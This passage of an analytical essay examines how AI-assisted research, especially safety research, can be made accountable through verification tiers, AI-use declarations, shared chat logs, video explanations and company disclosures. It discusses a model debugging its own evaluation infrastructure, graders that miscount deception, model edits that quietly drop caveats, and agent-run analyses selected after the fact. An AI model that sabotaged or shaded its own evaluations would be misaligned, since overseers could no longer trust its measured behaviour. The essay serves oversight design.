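Navaie acknowledges that stricter rules could favour rich companies over small teams. He responds that the tiers spare exploratory work, and he proposes public support such as shared testing tools, computing credits and money for replication. He also suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. The tiers help small teams less than they seem to, because a lone researcher who claims to have reduced deception is already at T2 and needs outside verification.

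That verification can take a lot of work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Most replications would be smaller, but few unfunded researchers could arrange even a modest one. Keeping a history of AI assistance takes much less work, since software for managing code already records who changed what. Venues could require that history now and phase in outside verification as funding allows.

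Another problem is that a company that accepts hostile replication and extra paperwork may fall behind competitors that don't. Navaie proposes that conferences require the records for publication, funders pay for verification, and regulators write similar requirements into codes of practice and purchasing rules. The first two measures would work for academics but would put little pressure on a company that funds its own research and publishes it in a system card. Regulation could bind such a company, but he thinks regulators are too slow to impose the whole code in time. Anthropic has undergone repeated reviews by METR, which suggests that some companies will accept outside scrutiny anyway, at least while they can control what the public sees.

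Researchers could also meet the code's formal requirements while ignoring its purpose. Navaie proposes several defences, including random checks of published files, minimum contents for red-team reports, public error reports, and a lottery that selects T2 and T3 claims for independent verification. As described, the lottery would not stop a laboratory from avoiding verification by assigning its strongest claims to a lower tier, although Navaie says it would, because claims labelled T1 never enter the draw. Preventing this would require an outsider to assign the tiers or the lottery to include some T1 claims.

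He also expects uncertainty registers to be harder to fake than ordinary checklists, and says that a competent checker would be suspicious of a register with no failure modes. But a language model can now write a plausible register in a minute, listing a dozen failure modes that nobody on the team has considered. A checker who only reads the register may well accept it, and would be more likely to discover the problem by picking an entry at random and asking the team what they did about it.

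## Do authors' declarations tell readers what they need?

Full records take effort to keep, so most venues rely on authors' declarations. These help readers only if authors make them and include something readers couldn't have guessed. Few journal authors who write with AI declare it. Far more do at computer science conferences, but nearly all of them report that a model polished their prose.

### How often authors declare AI use

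He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy. He and Bu estimated how much AI writing the journals published by calculating which mix of human and AI vocabulary best fitted the adjective frequencies in each batch of abstracts. This method can't show whether a particular paper contains AI writing. They found that AI writing had risen sharply since 2023, with no significant difference in growth between journals with and without policies.

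That result is less damning than the title suggests. Of the journals with policies, 3,556 required disclosure and only 27 banned AI writing. Disclosure rules aren't meant to reduce AI writing, so a better test is whether authors declare it. He and Bu searched 75,172 full texts from 2023 onwards and found 76 that declared AI writing help, about 0.1%. The share had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimated that for every paper that declared AI writing in that quarter, about 40 showed signs of it.

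About 70% of journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the declaring papers appeared in those journals. We would expect roughly this share if the policies made no difference, although journals vary in size and some policies may have been too new to matter. The ratio of 40 to 1 doesn't show how many authors broke a rule, because some journals had no rule, others exempted grammar checks, and the method can't distinguish polishing from drafting.

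*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found a higher rate. The study covers 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals and measures declarations in a random sample of 12,866 full texts, weighted to represent the whole. No article from before 2023 declared AI writing help, but 1.1% did in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

Most of the declarations came from Elsevier, where 7.0% of articles had one in 2025. The rate was 2.2% for MDPI, 1.4% for both IEEE and Wiley, and zero for the American Chemical Society. Without Elsevier, the overall share would have been 1.3%. Elsevier asks authors for a separate AI declaration, and Cokyasar concludes that the overall figure "largely records where authors are asked to declare". This probably also explains much of the gap between the two studies, because He and Bu's full texts were mostly open-access copies,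 while Cokyasar's sample included subscription articles.

Both figures are lower bounds on declarations and on AI use. He and Bu report declarations from methods and acknowledgments sections, so they may have missed some that had their own section. Cokyasar counted three forms of wording and would have missed others. Neither count could include declarations made in a submission form or cover letter, where Wiley's authors declare AI use, according to Guanlin Li's *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026). Both counts also leave out authors who used AI and didn't declare it.

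Both studies also counted only declarations about writing. They would have classed a safety paper as having no declaration if its only disclosure was a statement in the methods section that a model had graded the results. The figures therefore give almost no information about how often researchers disclose the uses that matter most for safety evidence.

Studies of other fields also find low disclosure rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%). In astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that 54% of papers from 2025 had AI help, while only 0.81% included a declaration.

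The astronomy researchers checked 150 papers in which they had detected no declaration and found that they had missed none. They conclude that they missed declarations in fewer than 2% of such papers, but 2% is more than twice the share of papers in which they found one. If they did miss that many, the ratio would be closer to 20 to 1, and most authors would still have declared nothing.

### What researchers want to know

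Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer science researchers on which uses of AI authors should disclose. Respondents rated 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always disclose). They rated each task with high human involvement, with low human involvement, and with the level of involvement unstated.

The average rating was 2.95, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96, and finding relevant literature 2.46. Respondents disagreed a good deal. They were volunteers recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, so they probably had stronger views than most researchers.

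Supervision affected ratings nearly as much as the task did. Low human involvement raised ratings by 0.49 points compared with an unstated level, and high involvement lowered them by 0.44. This 0.93-point difference is close to the 1.08-point gap between finding literature and proposing hypotheses. Low involvement had an especially large effect on ratings for data analysis, perhaps because respondents worried about errors that nobody would catch, which are also a risk with an AI-written grading script.

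Most respondents also wanted a statement to say that the authors take responsibility for the work (71%) and to describe human oversight (62%), but fewer than half wanted it to name the model. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest this is because only a few commercial models are in wide use and they have similar abilities. That reasoning doesn't apply to safety research, where readers need to know whether the model that helped was also the one being tested.

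Mohapatra and Pruthi propose mandatory disclosure for tasks that scored at least 3.5 in the survey. Only three did: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses. ICLR 2027 requires authors to declare AI use for all three, but also for four lower-rated tasks (designing experiments, translating, cleaning data and doing qualitative analysis). The survey didn't include ICLR's other five required tasks, which are implementing methods, interpreting results and three tasks involving mathematics.

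ICLR's list is stricter than the survey would support, but it doesn't account for the survey's finding about supervision. Authors must declare an AI-written grader whether they checked every line or never opened the file. ICLR's template invites authors to describe their checks but lets them decide how much detail to give.

The survey measures researchers' opinions, which don't always reflect what readers need. Code probably scored only 2.96 because computer scientists use AI for it every day. But in the deception study described earlier, a few faulty lines of code made the reported rate of lying five times too low.

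### What the statements contain

Authors have had little guidance on what to write in their declarations. Of the 35 conferences with disclosure policies, 29 borrowed closely from the policy of one of four professional societies, and Mohapatra and Pruthi found that none of those societies specified which details a declaration should include.

Mohapatra and Pruthi used a Gemini model to extract and classify 13,867 statements by authors. Most came from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, where 64% had a statement. The rest came from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, where 40% did. People checked samples of the model's work and mostly agreed with it.

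| Task | Survey rating | Share of ICLR 2026 statements | Share of EMNLP 2025 statements | ICLR 2027 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the text | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% | Recommended |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% | Recommended |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% | Required |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% | Required |

Authors mostly declared the uses that respondents cared about least. A reader of an AI statement will usually learn only that a model polished the text, which was also true of nearly every other paper with a statement. This isn't evidence that authors hid other uses, because editing may be the most common use, and a team that generated no synthetic data has none to declare.

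Polishing may also change more than authors realise. Cokyasar found that after ChatGPT's release, words that soften a claim, such as "may", fell 13% below their earlier trend in engineering abstracts, while emphatic words such as "clearly" rose 20% above theirs. The study can't show that AI caused this, and softening words didn't become rarer in the articles themselves. But we would expect this pattern if models sometimes cut caveats, as in the earlier sabotage test example.

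Most respondents wanted authors to accept responsibility, but authors did so in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones. This omission probably does little harm, since the conferences' rules make authors responsible whether or not they say so. An account of what they checked would be more useful.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also found one statement repeated word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. They ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and Pangram flagged the text as AI-generated. In the statement, the submitting authors report that a language model helped with rephrasing and grammar but had no part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and they take full responsibility for the content. The statement includes all the details that survey respondents expected.

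The statement might be true of all 95 papers, given how common polishing is. But a reader can't tell whether a given team thought about its own AI use or pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot, and can't tell a true statement from a false one.

### Why a separate field isn't enough

Giving the declaration its own place seems to make authors more likely to write one. Elsevier's authors declare AI writing help far more often than other publishers' authors. ICLR 2026, which encouraged a separate section, had a higher declaration rate than EMNLP 2025, which let authors use either the main text or a submission checklist. The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because ICLR's covers all submissions and EMNLP's covers only accepted papers.

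A separate disclosure field reminds authors to say something and lets an editor see at once if it is empty, but it doesn't give authors a reason to be specific. Any sentence will fill the field, and reviewers rarely have the records they would need to check it against the work. A detailed answer takes longer to write and gives reviewers more to object to. This may help explain why 91% of EMNLP's statements were only one or two sentences long.

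ICLR's task list for 2027 appears to have helped. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the statements in 160 randomly chosen submissions and sorted 159 of them by the most substantial use each reported. They placed 61 under writing help, 37 under code, 37 under help with the research, such as analysis or feedback on the design, and 24 under agents that did research work largely on their own. About 62% of the statements went beyond writing help. AI use probably grew between the two conferences, so the list can't explain all of the improvement.

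Many of these statements were still vague. One reported "data generation" without specifying which data, and others mentioned only "research development" or "research discussion". Most didn't name a model. Authors also tended to write that AI "assisted" or "helped" with experiments, which could mean anything from making a suggestion to running the whole study.

*RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, shows that a declaration can be specific. Its statement closely follows ICLR's template but adds a good deal to it. The team separates the models it studied, and the model that graded their runs, from the AI help it received as authors, then lists that help by task. An author reviewed every dataset field that AI had extracted. For the grading, the team refers readers to an appendix that compares the AI grader's verdicts with those of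 human graders.

Safety papers need the same separation, because "we used a language model" could refer to the model being studied, the model used to measure it or the assistant that wrote the code. The appendix is even more useful, because readers can judge the grader by its results instead of trusting the authors that they checked it.

No study appears to have examined declarations in AI safety papers. Mohapatra and Pruthi's audit and the sample that Leysen and colleagues read probably include some, but neither reports them separately, and none of the counts cover forum posts or system cards. ICLR groups its submissions by subject, so someone could count the safety papers fairly easily. It would be most useful to record whether authors say if the tested model, or a closely related one, helped with the work.

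### Whether honesty costs authors

He and Bu suggest that some authors don't disclose their use of AI because they expect reviewers to think less of them. Matsubara points out that journals rarely explain how they evaluate a declaration, so authors may fear a lower score. Some experiments support this fear, but their settings differ from peer review.

In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 786 online workers rate short essays and stories on a five-star scale. Other workers had written these alone, with ChatGPT as an editor, or by revising a ChatGPT draft. The researchers told about half of the raters how each piece was written.

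Disclosure lowered the average rating of pieces that ChatGPT had drafted. When ChatGPT had only edited, disclosure lowered the ratings of stories but did not significantly lower those of essays. In some cases it also made raters disagree more about the same piece. The effects were modest. For ChatGPT-drafted essays, disclosure lowered ratings by an average of 0.39 stars among raters who weren't very familiar with ChatGPT and 0.23 stars among those with little confidence in their own writing.

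The penalty for disclosure may also have partly offset an advantage. Pieces written with AI help, especially those ChatGPT had drafted, received higher ratings than unaided ones, and Li and colleagues note that these pieces might still be rated higher after disclosure. The researchers caution against reading much into this, because the writers had chosen how to work.

Readers with more relevant expertise reacted differently. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge research abstracts. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one edited by a model, and one written by a model from the full paper. The researchers told one group which version they were reading and asked the other to guess.

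Readers who guessed the source of an abstract were right 35 times out of 98, no better than chance. Readers who knew the source trusted the abstracts more. On a scale from −2 to +2, their average trust in edited abstracts was 0.83, compared with 0.28 among guessers. For original abstracts, the averages were 0.78 and 0.38, and for fully AI-written ones they were nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.51. When informed readers saw all three versions together, 55% preferred the edited one.

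Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency itself may build trust, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. They asked the uninformed group to look for signs of AI, which probably made those readers more suspicious than someone reading an ordinary paper with no disclosure statement. The reported tests also compare each trust rating with neutral, not the two groups with each other. The study still suggests that experts don't automatically mark down a text because a model edited it.

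In both experiments, readers had more reservations about AI drafting than about AI editing. Familiarity with the tools may explain why the results otherwise differ. Everyone in Akpinar and colleagues' study had used language models, while the penalty for ChatGPT-drafted text in the earlier study came mainly from people who knew ChatGPT less well. If so, the penalty may shrink as more people use these tools.

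Neither study had reviewers score full papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that ICLR papers with signs of AI writing often received lower scores, but those papers may have been weaker, and the study measured AI use that was detected rather than declared. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

Researchers tested whether AI-use statements affect the ratings given by AI reviewers, which some conferences now use alongside people. They took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, replaced only the AI-use statement, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI models. Declaring AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference compared with declaring no AI use. Three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings, by about 0.1 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, when told that an agent had planned and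 run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. All six gave lower ratings when told that AI had produced the paper alone.

Even a small penalty for disclosure can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer decided everything and only one paper disclosed an agent's work. Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review anyway, but for the models with a significant penalty, disclosure raised that share by 8 to 18 percentage points. Real conferences combine several reviews, so the effect there is likely to be smaller.

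This matters for safety research because agents already design and run alignment experiments. The agent statement was also more explicit than most real ones, in which authors tend to write that AI "assisted". Leysen and colleagues didn't test whether the vaguer wording would have avoided the penalty. If it would, authors who describe an agent's work clearly are worse off than those who describe it vaguely, and readers don't get the information they most need.

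### Telling reviewers how to read a declaration

Guanlin Li proposes giving reviewers rules for handling authors' disclosures of AI use. He examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies, and found detailed duties for authors but almost nothing on how reviewers should treat what authors disclose. Only Wiley stated that using AI to prepare a manuscript is not grounds for rejection, but it said so in its guidelines for authors, which reviewers may never see. None of the ten organizations had an appeals process for authors who think a declaration counted against them.

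He recommends four changes:

- reviewer guidelines should state that disclosed AI use is not in itself a reason to reject a paper or lower its score
- reviewers should treat a declaration as a sign of the author's openness, not as evidence about the quality of the research
- this protection should cover every level of AI use, unless the reviewer can name a specific concern about the work
- existing complaints procedures should cover disputes about disclosed AI use

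His case for these rules rests partly on an experiment by Li and colleagues. He describes it as a test of manuscripts, but the raters were online workers judging short essays and stories. The proposal is still reasonable, because authors can fear a penalty even if none exists. Two medical journals have moved in this direction. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced that both journals now require an AI statement in every paper, and wrote that there should be no "penalty" for using AI.

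His second recommendation doesn't suit safety research very well. Learning that an AI wrote the grader should affect how closely a reviewer examines the results, or there would be little point in asking. The exception for specific concerns is a better guide. A specific concern would be that the tested model graded its own answers and nobody regraded a sample, not just that the authors used AI. A reviewer with that concern can ask for the regrading instead of taking off a point.

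Leysen and colleagues also think doubt should lead to scrutiny, but they suggest that venues consider hiding the statement from AI reviewers. They argue that AI use shouldn't matter when a reviewer is checking claims or reproducing results. Hiding the statement would prevent the penalty, but it would also remove a useful hint about where to look for errors. A venue could instead have reviewers, human or AI, score the paper before reading the statement. They could then use the statement to decide what to check, and change the score only if they found a problem.

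## Do shared chat logs make authors accountable?

A reviewer who doubts a declaration could check it against the conversation with the AI. If the researcher in the deception study shared the chat in which a model wrote the grading code, a reviewer could see what the researcher asked for and what the model produced. The *Science* journals once required full prompts, and Elsevier's editors may ask for documentation. But a chat log may not show whether the authors can explain and defend the result.

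### Five kinds of record

Researchers can share a link to a chat on the AI company's site, an exported transcript, the version history of a document or their code, or a log of everything an agent did.

| Record | Who controls it | Can the author alter or delete it? | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a chat on the AI company's site | The company hosts the page, but the user decides what to share | Usually | Standing instructions, attached files, hidden reasoning, other chats |
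| Exported transcript | The author | Yes, with any text editor | Anything the author cuts, and sometimes the model version |
| Document version history | The document's owner, on the host's servers | Partly, since pasting the text into a new document leaves the history behind | The prompts, and where pasted text came from |
| Code history | The research team | Yes, though a rewritten history won't match other people's earlier copies | The prompts, rejected suggestions, and AI changes that nobody marked |
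| Agent log | Whoever runs the agent | Yes, unless the log goes to a system they can't alter | Hidden reasoning, earlier runs, and the system prompt (the instructions a company gives its model before any conversation starts) |

Some coding tools mark AI-written changes by adding a line that names the model as a co-author. Users can switch this off, so an unmarked change may still be AI-written. An agent log can be the fullest record because it can include every command the agent ran and every result. But AI companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so even this log may omit the step that led the model to treat half-truths as honest.

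Links are the easiest record to share, but the user keeps a good deal of control over them. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that someone with a personal account can share a whole conversation or a single reply, update the shared copy later, and delete the link at any time. Deleting the conversation or the account also removes the link. Claude's links work in much the same way, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. But Mistral tells users of its chatbot, Le Chat, that they can't revoke access to a chat once they have shared it. That gives readers a more stable record, though it also means authors can't withdraw something they shared by mistake.

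The links also leave out some of the model's input. Claude's links omit attached files and the raw data that the model fetched from connected tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, ChatGPT's links don't show a user's custom instructions, which apply to all of that user's chats.

A shared chat link that leaves out custom instructions could badly mislead a reader. Suppose the researcher in the deception study had once written "count half-truths as honest" in their custom instructions, and then asked ChatGPT in an ordinary chat to write a grader. The link would show a neutral request and a grader that accepts half-truths for no visible reason. A reader would blame the model for a decision the researcher had made and perhaps forgotten.

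### Authentic but incomplete

A chat link on the AI company's own site is fairly good evidence that the conversation took place, and much better evidence than an exported file. It is weaker evidence of who took part, because ChatGPT's shared links are anonymous by default. This anonymity suits conferences that review papers anonymously, but accountability requires an identified person, so the authors still have to state in the paper that the chat was theirs.

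An authentic page can also be deceptive. Kaspersky (2025), a security company, described criminals who bought Google ads aimed at Mac users searching for "chatgpt atlas". The ads led to a real shared conversation on the official ChatGPT site that looked like an installation guide. The criminals had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, then removed everything except the installation steps. Anyone who followed them installed software that stole their data.

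Authors are more likely to trim a log for innocent reasons, such as hiding a silly question or sparing readers a long digression. Many chatbots also let a user go back, reword a prompt and get a new reply, so the version a reader sees may be the fourth attempt. A reader who checks only that the address is genuine would miss both kinds of change.

Authors also choose which conversations to share. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,547 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. The paper acknowledges that these are only a subset of real use, made up of exchanges developers thought worth showing to others. This selection is a modest limitation in a study of programming habits, but in a scientific paper it can reverse the conclusion.

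### One log out of 40

Suppose a team is testing a training method that is meant to make a model less deceptive but has no effect. The team has an AI agent compare the model's answers before and after training. The agent could do this in many reasonable ways, such as grading more or less strictly, dropping unclear scenarios, or looking only at certain topics. Suppose each analysis has a 1 in 20 chance of showing an improvement by luck.

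A team that runs one analysis will probably find nothing. If it runs 40 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious improvement, the chance of at least one spurious finding is about 87% (1 − 0.95^40), and on average there will be two. Even 14 runs make a spurious finding more likely than not. People used to need weeks to try 40 analyses, which limited the problem somewhat, but an agent might do it overnight.

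The team publishes the improvement with the log of the run that found it, and withholds the logs of the other 39 runs. The published log is genuine and contains every prompt from that run. Anyone who repeats that analysis on the same data will get the same improvement, so the result also passes a reproducibility test.

How confident a reader should be in a result depends heavily on the number of hidden runs. Suppose an analysis would show an improvement 80% of the time if the method works and 5% of the time if it doesn't, and a reader starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If the team planned and ran one analysis and it showed an improvement, the reader should be about 94% confident that the method works. If the team ran 40 and picked the best, an improvement was almost certain if the method works and 87% likely if it doesn't. The reader should then be only about 53% confident, even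 though the published log could be identical in both cases.

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so they are not fully independent. The chance of a spurious finding would be between 5% and 87%, and readers could not easily tell where in that range it fell.

The team could remove most of the problem by submitting the full list of analyses to a public registry before seeing any results, and then reporting them all. Readers would see an improvement in perhaps two of the 40 analyses, which is what they should expect from a method that does nothing. The team could also count only results that luck would produce once in 800 analyses, which would reduce the chance of any spurious finding among the 40 to about 5%.

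Navaie's code already asks researchers to register their hypotheses and to write an analysis plan for experimental findings. The plan matters more here, because the hypothesis "this method reduces deception" is compatible with all 40 analyses.

A dishonest team could try 40 analyses in private and register only the one that worked. It would gain little if the registered run had to use new data, since a lucky result would have only a 1 in 20 chance of happening again. New data is often easy to collect in this kind of research, because the team can ask the model more questions. The registry would need to be public and searchable, though, or the team could register 40 separate plans and mention only one.

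### Reproducing the work from the log

Readers can use a shared log only if its link works. *DevGPT* (2023), an early dataset of shared ChatGPT conversations, includes 94 links from the descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. All but one of the links worked when collected. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (2025) searched accepted pull requests in mid-2024 and found 205 with a link, but in 29 of those (14%) the link was broken or invalid. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) started with 2,118 discussions and pull requests and dropped 177 (about 8%) because the conversations were no longer accessible.

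The samples differ too much to give a rate of decay, but losing even 8% of records within about a year would be a poor result for a journal, whose readers may want them decades later. Users can also delete links, so a dead one might mean that an author closed an old account or removed something awkward. Journals could avoid both the loss and the ambiguity by having authors deposit a copy of the log with the paper.

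A log that survives may still not contain enough to reproduce the work. *DevGPT* recorded the date, prompts and model version of each conversation, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and companies retire old models. Repeating the prompts is therefore unlikely to produce the same grading script, so a reader who wants to check the deception rate needs the script itself.

The script that a model wrote may also differ from the one the team used. *PatchTrack* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2025) compared ChatGPT's suggestions with the final code in pull requests whose developers said they had used it. The median share of suggested code that developers adopted was 25%, and they often extracted a fragment or reworked the suggestion over several rounds. In one unusual case, a developer asked for a program that would block changes labeled "do NOT merge yet" and copied the answer into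 the project word for word.

For most of those projects, the chat log alone would give a misleading picture of the final code. With the code history as well, a reader could see what the model proposed, what the developer kept, and what changed later. For the deception study, the two records would show whether the model or the researcher wrote the lines that mishandle half-truths, and whether anyone edited them after the first results.

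### Whether a log shows understanding

Li and colleagues found that most of the GitHub conversations lasted only one to three turns, and that developers shared them mainly to show tasks they had handed to ChatGPT. A log like this might contain a request for a grading script, the script, and a request to make it faster. The log would look the same whether the researcher then spent two days testing the script or none, because people do most of their checking outside the chat.

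Longer logs can reveal more. If the researcher had asked why the script marked a certain half-truth as honest, and then had the model fix the script, the log would be some evidence that the researcher had looked at the grades. But the researcher could still have accepted a bad answer.

Edits to AI-written code are also weaker evidence of checking than they seem. Ogenrwot and Businge found that what developers adopted depended on how well the code fitted the project, how much work integration would take, and whether maintainers trusted it. They caution against treating adoption as a sign that the code was correct. A researcher might rewrite half of an AI-written grader to match the team's file formats without examining its definition of a lie.

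### What NeurIPS asked authors to prove

The NeurIPS position paper track has gone further than asking authors to keep records. NeurIPS asked the authors of the 123 papers that could still avoid rejection for a link to an online copy with a version history, in which they had to identify three versions:

- a draft from before they used AI, showing that they had developed the substance themselves
- the draft immediately after the AI's most substantial edits
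- the paper as submitted

They also had to provide an analysis showing that the AI's edits had added no new substance and that they had checked the text, with their own later edits as evidence. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence if authors gave good reasons for it.

This analysis is a better test than a chat log would have been, because an earlier draft can establish what the authors had worked out before they opened the chatbot, which is when a chat log starts. The authors also have to explain the changes themselves.

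The analysis has gaps, however. The track's AI policy told authors to state how they had used AI but didn't tell them to keep a version history, so an author who saved each draft over the last one could have followed the policy and still had little version history to show. A dishonest author could retype a chatbot's ideas as the first draft. The analysis also looks for substance that the AI added, but a model can do more harm by removing something. In the earlier sabotage example, the edit that cut the caveat added nothing new, so it could pass this part of the test.

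The chairs deliberately put the burden of proof on authors, arguing that the research community shouldn't have to draw fine distinctions between responsible and irresponsible AI writing, and that authors who use AI extensively should document what they did. They expect such audit trails to become the default. But they don't appear to have published how many of the 123 papers survived or what the successful dossiers contained. Without that information, other venues can't tell whether the successful authors were careful or just happened to write in an online editor.

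### STOC's videos

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, is trying to test authors' understanding more directly. Every submission to its 2027 meeting needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, and that the people who submit them may not understand the problem, the field or the result. STOC doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

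A chat log wouldn't show that the authors could follow the argument, though it might interest people who want to know how the model found a proof. STOC's *Call for Papers* does require authors to disclose substantive AI use in the paper, and the explanation of the policies suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph even in papers that used no AI.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare slides and edit the recording, but an author must give the talk. The video can't correct an error or supply a missing proof. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. That is a harsh penalty for a bad speaker, although STOC says it will ignore production quality.

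The main weakness of a recording is that viewers can't ask the presenter questions. An author could have a model write a clear script, rehearse it and deliver it well, and only a follow-up question would show how much they had understood. The rule also requires only one presenter, so it doesn't test the other authors. A short live interview would be more convincing, but it would be much harder to arrange for every paper.

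Safety research would need a different kind of video, because the deception study's author could give a good talk about the 0.1% rate without knowing how the grader treats half-truths. A safety venue could have a reviewer invent a few answers, including a half-truth, and ask the author on video to predict and explain how the code would grade each one. The author would have to understand the code to predict correctly, and running it on the half-truth would expose the grader's fault.

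### Whether anyone will look

By November 2026, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, whose videos would run to between 555 and 830 hours in total. If three of the 99 committee members watched each video, each member would spend about 17 to 25 hours watching. That is a lot to add to reviewing, but it is possible, and outside reviewers could share the work. STOC expects people to use the videos particularly when they suspect that a model wrote a paper and its authors don't understand it, which would take much less time than watching them all.

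*The STOC Video* (Huiberts, 2026) gives viewing figures for a talk about a paper from the previous year's conference. Only about 20% of viewers were still watching after two minutes, and around 7% reached the end. Casual YouTube viewers have less reason to persist than a reviewer with a decision to make, so the figures are only a rough guide to how reviewers would behave, but they suggest that authors should put the most important explanation near the start.

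Chat logs are less inviting than talks. LessWrong's 2025 policy let people put unedited transcripts of research conversations in collapsible sections, as long as the post made sense without them. This is sensible for readers, but it rests on the assumption that many will never open the transcript.

Agent logs can be too long for anyone to read in full. The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment worked for 800 cumulative hours. If they had logged 5,000 words an hour, the log would be four million words long and take about 267 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reader could ask another model to search the log, but would then have to decide how far to trust that model's summary.

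Authors could make long logs easier to use by marking the few places that matter, such as where the agent wrote the grader, first ran it, and made each later change to it. A reviewer could read those parts and a few others chosen at random, in case the authors had marked only the flattering ones.

A log can also give authors a reason to be careful even if nobody reads it at first, because it may show what went wrong if another team later fails to reproduce the result. This only works if the log still exists and the authors can't change it unnoticed. A deposited copy with a tamper-evident history would meet both conditions, unlike a link that the authors can delete.

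### Privacy and dangerous material

Researchers have good reasons to hesitate before publishing their chats. A working conversation may include a colleague's unpublished idea, a participant's personal details or a blunt opinion of a rival's paper. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* advises people to treat a public link as public, because anyone who has it can pass it on, and turning it off doesn't delete copies other people have made. Anthropic asks search engines not to list the pages but can't guarantee they will all comply. OpenAI once let ChatGPT users make shared chats visible to search engines but later removed the option, as Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reported.

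Private logs carry some risk too. ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a former chief executive accused of securities fraud to disclose his AI chats to prosecutors. A company's lawyers might reasonably worry about a log in which a safety researcher tells a model that the latest tests look inadequate. If they told staff to delete their chats, a court would be less likely to see the researcher's doubt, but anyone reviewing the company's safety claims would also be less likely to see it.

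Many safety researchers can't share their chats through a public link. Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can't create public links, though an administrator can let them invite specific outsiders. Links from ChatGPT's business and university workspaces open only for eligible members of the same workspace. A reviewer at another institution would need an exported transcript, which is easier to alter. Inviting the reviewer to the original chat would be better where the plan allows it, but the reviewer would have to sign in, which could reveal their name to the authors.

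Some logs are also too dangerous to publish, such as one in which a model explains how to make a weapon. Removing the instructions protects the public, but then readers can't judge whether the model's help was real. Navaie's disclosure ladder would let vetted outsiders see the full log. If the team published a hash of the full log alongside the redacted copy, those outsiders could confirm that they had received the same file, but they still wouldn't know how many other runs the team had left out.

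## What AI companies report about their models' part in safety work

AI companies hold most of the records that outsiders would need to check their safety claims, so readers depend on what the companies choose to report. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models help test one another, and that one of them helped debug the tests used to evaluate it.

### Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". In it, Anthropic discloses that staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems when time was short. That infrastructure includes programs like the harness and grader in the earlier examples.

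Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure its capabilities. It considered the risk not significant because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason rests partly on tests that the model may have helped to debug, and neither reason covers honest mistakes. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was developing mitigations but didn't describe them.

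This disclosure is more informative than most AI-use statements in conference papers because it identifies the model that helped as the one being tested. But Anthropic didn't specify which tests Opus 4.6 debugged, how much code it changed or who reviewed the changes. Readers can't tell whether, for example, the model fixed a crash in one coding benchmark or rewrote the scoring for a deception test.

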